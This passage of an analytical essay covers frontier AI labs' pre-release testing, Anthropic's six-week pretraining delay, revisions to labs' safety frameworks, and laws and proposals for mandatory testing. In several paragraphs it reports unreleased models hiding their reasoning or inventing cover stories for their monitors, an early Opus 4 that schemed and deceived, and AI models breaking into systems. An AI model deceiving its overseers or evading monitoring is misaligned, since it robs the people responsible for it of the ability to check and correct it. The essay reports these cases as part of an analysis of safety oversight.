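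*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other measures that accompanied the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, which had delayed some launches.

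Most of this is containment or slower training. The hold on releases is the closest to testing that can delay a launch, since Anthropic has to judge its misuse detectors good enough before it sells the model widely. Some of the staff who moved will presumably run evaluations, but Anthropic hasn't committed to a longer testing window or to giving government testers more than a few working days.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Pre-release tests don't cover that use, because a model can influence the next one without being released.

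Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to the Indian Express. If the rule had applied and all three had counted as frontier models, researchers would have gone without the newest one for 42 days in total. They could still have used the previous model, so they would have lost only the newer model's advantage over it, not 42 days of research. The rule may still be worth having, but its effect on pace is probably small unless Anthropic lengthens the delay.

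Amodei denied that an incident caused the training delay, so the link to a backlash is indirect. The breach at OpenAI helped persuade him in September that the industry should slow down, and Anthropic had also had incidents. But he was also reacting to how fast AI was advancing, and he might have postponed the training even if no model had broken into anything. It is too early to tell whether the change will last, because the postponed training isn't due to start until January.

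### Faster progress behind the pauses

Three weeks before that announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. After an 11-week investigation, it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. On a benchmark index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's overall estimate is less certain, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

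As a rough calculation, suppose the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, and then work carried on at 1.9 times the old rate. Over a year, Anthropic would still make as much progress as it used to make in about 87 weeks (46 × 1.9). At 1.5, the low end of the interval, it would be 69 weeks. But Anthropic is postponing only one training run while other work continues, so the actual slowdown should be smaller.

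Most of the year METR studied came before the breach, and nearly all of it came before the September essay, so its figures don't show that the promises to slow down were empty. They do mean that testers have to handle larger changes in less time. A testing window of the same length now covers about twice as much new ability as it did, so the extra testing since July may only have kept up with the models.

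The assessment also illustrates the current extent and limits of outside review. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would help others go faster and so make the risks worse. That argument is reasonable, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. Readers have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, though METR was at least able to disclose the redactions.

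Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that testing was keeping up. More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios about internal debates at the two companies, where many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, a company could learn less from each evaluation even while running more of them than ever.

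Some employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These sources are anonymous, so their accounts should be read with the same caution as the earlier leaks. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that cost it money, and pointed to its pretraining delay. The debate is mildly encouraging, since one way a backlash reaches a company's managers is through employees who object.

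One option under discussion was to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only inside the company. Customers couldn't misuse them, but a company under public pressure could reduce the number of releases it had to answer for without improving its testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face breach supports this, because the public had no access to the models responsible.

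### Whether caution was good business

Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about it. In a share prospectus filed on 26 October, the company listed among its business risks that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month. A month later, 11 days after its stock market debut, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety.

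The critic also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when pretraining starts. Anthropic itself decides when it is ready and which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The critic concedes that the prospectus gives some reason to believe in the delay, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

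Other critics suspect that the rules Amodei wants would protect large companies from smaller ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays an argument from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, that only the leading labs can afford the lawyers. That doesn't explain why Anthropic would postpone its own training before any such law exists, though it may be a good objection to a law. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, which had supported his call in September, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This shows that a lab which slows down can't count on its rivals to do the same, though it doesn't show that Google tested the models badly.

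Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WPXI. This doesn't show that the delay caused the rise. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy the stock, as Tech Trenches notes. The stock had also fallen a long way since its debut. Six days earlier, it had briefly traded below its offer price before the market opened, on the morning Axios published the employees' fears, but that timing doesn't show that the fears caused the drop.

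The backlash argument depends on companies finding caution profitable, so a selfish motive wouldn't count against it, even if investors did reward the delay. Amodei describes one way caution can become profitable. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Losing recruits this way corresponds to R in the two-lab example, the penalty for looking less careful than a rival. His account is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in it.

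The commercial criticism matters more if announcing a delay earns Anthropic the same reward whether or not it uses the time to make its next model safer. An embedded evaluator could help by confirming when pretraining starts in January and what Anthropic did during the delay.

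## Whether commitments and laws keep testing in place

Anthropic chose to delay its next model and could have reversed that decision at any time. Most testing before a release is just as voluntary, and companies do it because they promised to or because they always have. When a rival releases sooner by testing less, a company's promise to test becomes harder to keep, and whether the company keeps it depends partly on whether anyone can enforce it.

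### Promises without a penalty

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. The promise covered only models more powerful than the best at the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't.

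Neither agreement gave anyone the power to inspect the companies or fine them. British lawmakers used an open letter to accuse Google of a breach of trust over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Seoul promise pushed companies to write safety frameworks, but each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them and still comply.

In October 2024, Anthropic deleted a testing commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts safeguards into levels that get stricter as models become more dangerous. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the tests that would warn of level 4 before any of its models reached level 3. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) points out that Anthropic still hadn't defined them when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level-3 safeguards, in May 2025. This didn't break the policy,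 because the requirement was no longer in it.

Anthropic also loosened its level-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, according to the list of revisions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard no longer required protection against theft of a model's weights by employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

Only the deleted requirement concerned testing, and Anthropic deleted it seven months ahead, so this is weak evidence of a last-minute cut to tests. The timing of the security change is more suspicious. Either change could have been a sensible correction to a rule that had proved impractical. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a rule or removing one it is about to break, because the company ends up complying in both cases.

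Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Opus 4, which schemed and deceived. Anthropic made its own fixes, but it doesn't appear to have asked Apollo to test the final version, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Clauses that respond to rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. Under the new version, if another company "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

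The clause is about safeguards, so a rival that only skips its tests doesn't trigger it. OpenAI would still have to test its own model to know which safeguards it needed. OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk most easily after a rival had released a dangerous model, because a second one adds less to the total risk if criminals can already use the first. A company can also do very little and still be more protective than a careless rival. If three companies each promised only to be slightly more protective than the least careful one, all three could end up with weak safeguards.

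Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it would give critics something to react to. Critics of the clause itself include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Fortune (2025) reports another criticism of the same rewrite, that OpenAI had made it voluntary instead of mandatory to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. That change did not depend on what rivals did.

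Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development and deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

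Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

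The two-lab example supports him up to a point, since a lab that tests fully loses the market to a rival that rushes. But the argument applies much more strongly to an indefinite pause than to testing. Three more weeks of tests would let a rival overtake a company only if the rival was less than three weeks behind. Anthropic also weakened its own argument nine months later when it postponed pretraining by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, since it was evidently willing to be cautious alone even though it didn't want to be bound to do so.

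Some of Anthropic's revisions have made its policy stricter. The February version introduced regular risk reports, and in April Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, request external reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the Trust couldn't be sure of still having those powers the following year.

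### What the laws require

In June 2025, Amodei argued that companies might become less willing to disclose their tests as models grew more powerful, so the law might have to give them a reason to continue, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Several American states have since passed such laws. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes those in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation, meaning that they require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

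| Measure | What it requires about testing | Who it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest general-purpose models | Evaluations, including adversarial testing, and work to reduce the risks found | Companies offering such models in the EU, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework, following it, and publishing a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with over $500 million in annual revenue; lighter duties for smaller ones | Since January 2026 |
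| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53, with faster reporting of incidents | Large developers of frontier models | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosing safety procedures and tests | Developers of advanced models | Passed in early 2026 |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Optional certification by private bodies that the state would approve | Developers that apply | Introduced in 2025 |
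| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor, both voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed in September 2026 |

The EU's law requires testing regardless of what a company has promised. The details are in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Besides running their own tests, signatories normally have to bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models about as safe as one already assessed. They send the European Commission a report on each model but don't need its approval before release. The Commission can act afterwards, and in serious cases can order a company to withdraw a model.

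California law lets large developers choose their own tests. Each must describe, in a framework, how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. It can change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that quietly stopped running a promised test would therefore break the law, but it might not if it first openly removed the test from its framework.

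Companies have responded by separating their legally enforceable commitments from their voluntary ones. OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the EU code. Its main policy is still the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that OpenAI says go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. Keeping two documents is reasonable if the law defines risks differently, as OpenAI says it does. But courts may be least able to enforce the strictest promises.

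The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in every 18 hours or so. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. A fine that size is large enough to affect a company's decision about whether to skip two weeks of tests, if the company expects to be caught.

SB 813 as introduced would have given companies with certified models a defence if someone sued over harm those models caused. This would have rewarded companies for accepting outside checks, but it would also have lowered L, the loss a company expects from a failure. That would have been a good trade only if the certifying bodies were stricter than the courts, but those bodies would have competed for customers, much as New York's garages do.

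The White House accord followed the summer's break-ins by AI models. Amodei says it calls for something like embedded evaluators across the industry. But TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes it as a "morally binding" agreement under which the companies mostly police themselves. An opinion piece published soon after the signing, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, complains that the United States still has no licensing of frontier AI, no independent testing before release and no legal authority to halt it. The accord looks much like the 2023 promises, with better outside checks but no stronger enforcement.

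### Proposals for mandatory tests

In his June essay, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and compared AI models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable.

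Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was narrower. According to TechSpot, which relied on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its models. They would have 72 hours to report a model that could cause $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release, and no other agency could intervene. Anthropic said the draft represented the framework it had advocated since June.

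The October draft puts the burden of proof on the government, much as American drug law did before 1962. This matters most when testers are short of time. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it couldn't develop the experiments it needed. Under the draft, an evaluator like that would have nothing to report and the release would go ahead, whereas a company that needed approval first would have to wait.

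On 30 November Amodei asked for stronger rules, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would have to examine the model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as public releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. He also wants limits on how fast AI improves itself and how fast abilities advance across the industry.

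One of those limits is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that it would stop a company from using a new model to develop later ones. The company could still sell the model on the first day if it passed its tests. *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, adds that regulators could extend the period and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor.

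The proposed 60-day wait would restrict research far more than Anthropic's 14-day trial. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, about one every 40 days. If all three had been subject to a 14-day wait, researchers could have used the newest model for about 26 of every 40 days. With a 60-day wait, researchers would always have been at least one model behind, because the next model would have been finished before the wait for the previous one ended. Testers would have more time before a model helped build its successor, though not necessarily before customers got it.

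Even so, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He thinks AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations, and would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

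Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed is the October draft, which would also override some state laws. That draft is weaker than the essay's proposals, which supports his doubt so far. It would let officials block a model only through a judge and only for a catastrophe. But Anthropic did help pass the state laws, and Amodei now promises to make the stronger proposals one of his top priorities. Bullock says an easy way to find out would be to write the bill the essay describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it.

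Congress may take up AI legislation soon, because Democrats will control both houses from January. Stanton reports that their Senate leaders are preparing a comprehensive bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. A compulsory federal test is therefore possible but unlikely in the next two years.

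### Objections to compulsory testing

Critics of such rules say they would protect large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Licensed testers and compliance staff do cost small companies proportionally more, so lawmakers usually exempt small developers, as California did with its $500 million revenue limit. But companies with little to lose have the strongest reason to rush, so exempting companies by revenue frees the ones most tempted to skip tests. A limit based on a model's abilities would be better, but it would require measuring those abilities first.

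Foreign rivals are a harder problem because they may ignore a law that binds American labs, leaving those labs to test fully while a rival rushes. Amodei wants to slow China down by other means, and Stanton quotes his proposals to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centres, and protect American models from theft. If this preserved a lead of several months, American labs could spend a few weeks testing and still be ahead. A country can also regulate what companies sell within its borders, as the EU does, so a foreign company that wants those customers has to test too. Neither approach does much about a dangerous model that anyone can download.

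A legal minimum could also become the most that companies do. If a law listed ten tests, a company short of time would have a good excuse to run only those ten, including any that had stopped being informative, as Cybench did for Opus 4.6. In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. He also argues that following the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This is a good safeguard, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes still has a reason to look for dangers the listed tests don't cover.

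Some critics doubt that regulators could apply any such rules well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. Common Dreams quotes them warning of "safety-washing", in which companies continue to take risks "but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi similarly worries that companies could satisfy the rules with ineffective tests. Weak elicitation would be an obvious way to do this. These concerns are good reasons to let testers decide how hard to push a model and to treat an inconclusive result as a failure. They give less support to leaving the tests to companies, which know little more than regulators about predicting the dangers and have more to gain from passing.

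### Which rules would last

A rule can stop one company's skipped test from becoming normal only if it still works after others have started skipping. Reputation doesn't, because the penalty for looking careless disappears once everyone rushes, but a fine applies whatever the rival does. In the two-lab example with L at 20, rushing gains a lab 3 whether or not its rival rushes, so a fine of more than 3 makes both labs test if regulators catch every skipped test. If they catch only one in three, the fine has to be more than 9.

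Of the laws in the table, the EU's testing duty comes closest to this, if the Commission is willing to impose fines. Amodei's proposal for licensed testers who can hold up a release would be stronger still, because a company couldn't just pay a fine and launch early. SB 53 should stop missing reports from becoming normal, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. It would do less about a test that every company had openly dropped from its framework. The White House accord and the companies' own policies offer little protection, and OpenAI's clause could spread one company's lower standards to another.

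A company that restores a test after a scandal may drop it again once people stop paying attention. SB 53 helps by turning a promise in a company's compliance framework into a duty, and by making the company explain itself publicly if it later withdraws the promise. But the law covers catastrophic risks, which OpenAI's sycophancy test doesn't address, so OpenAI can't use it to make that test more durable. Embedded evaluators can notice a dropped test or weaker elicitation that the public would miss, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited them in and can ask them to leave unless Congress makes their access compulsory.
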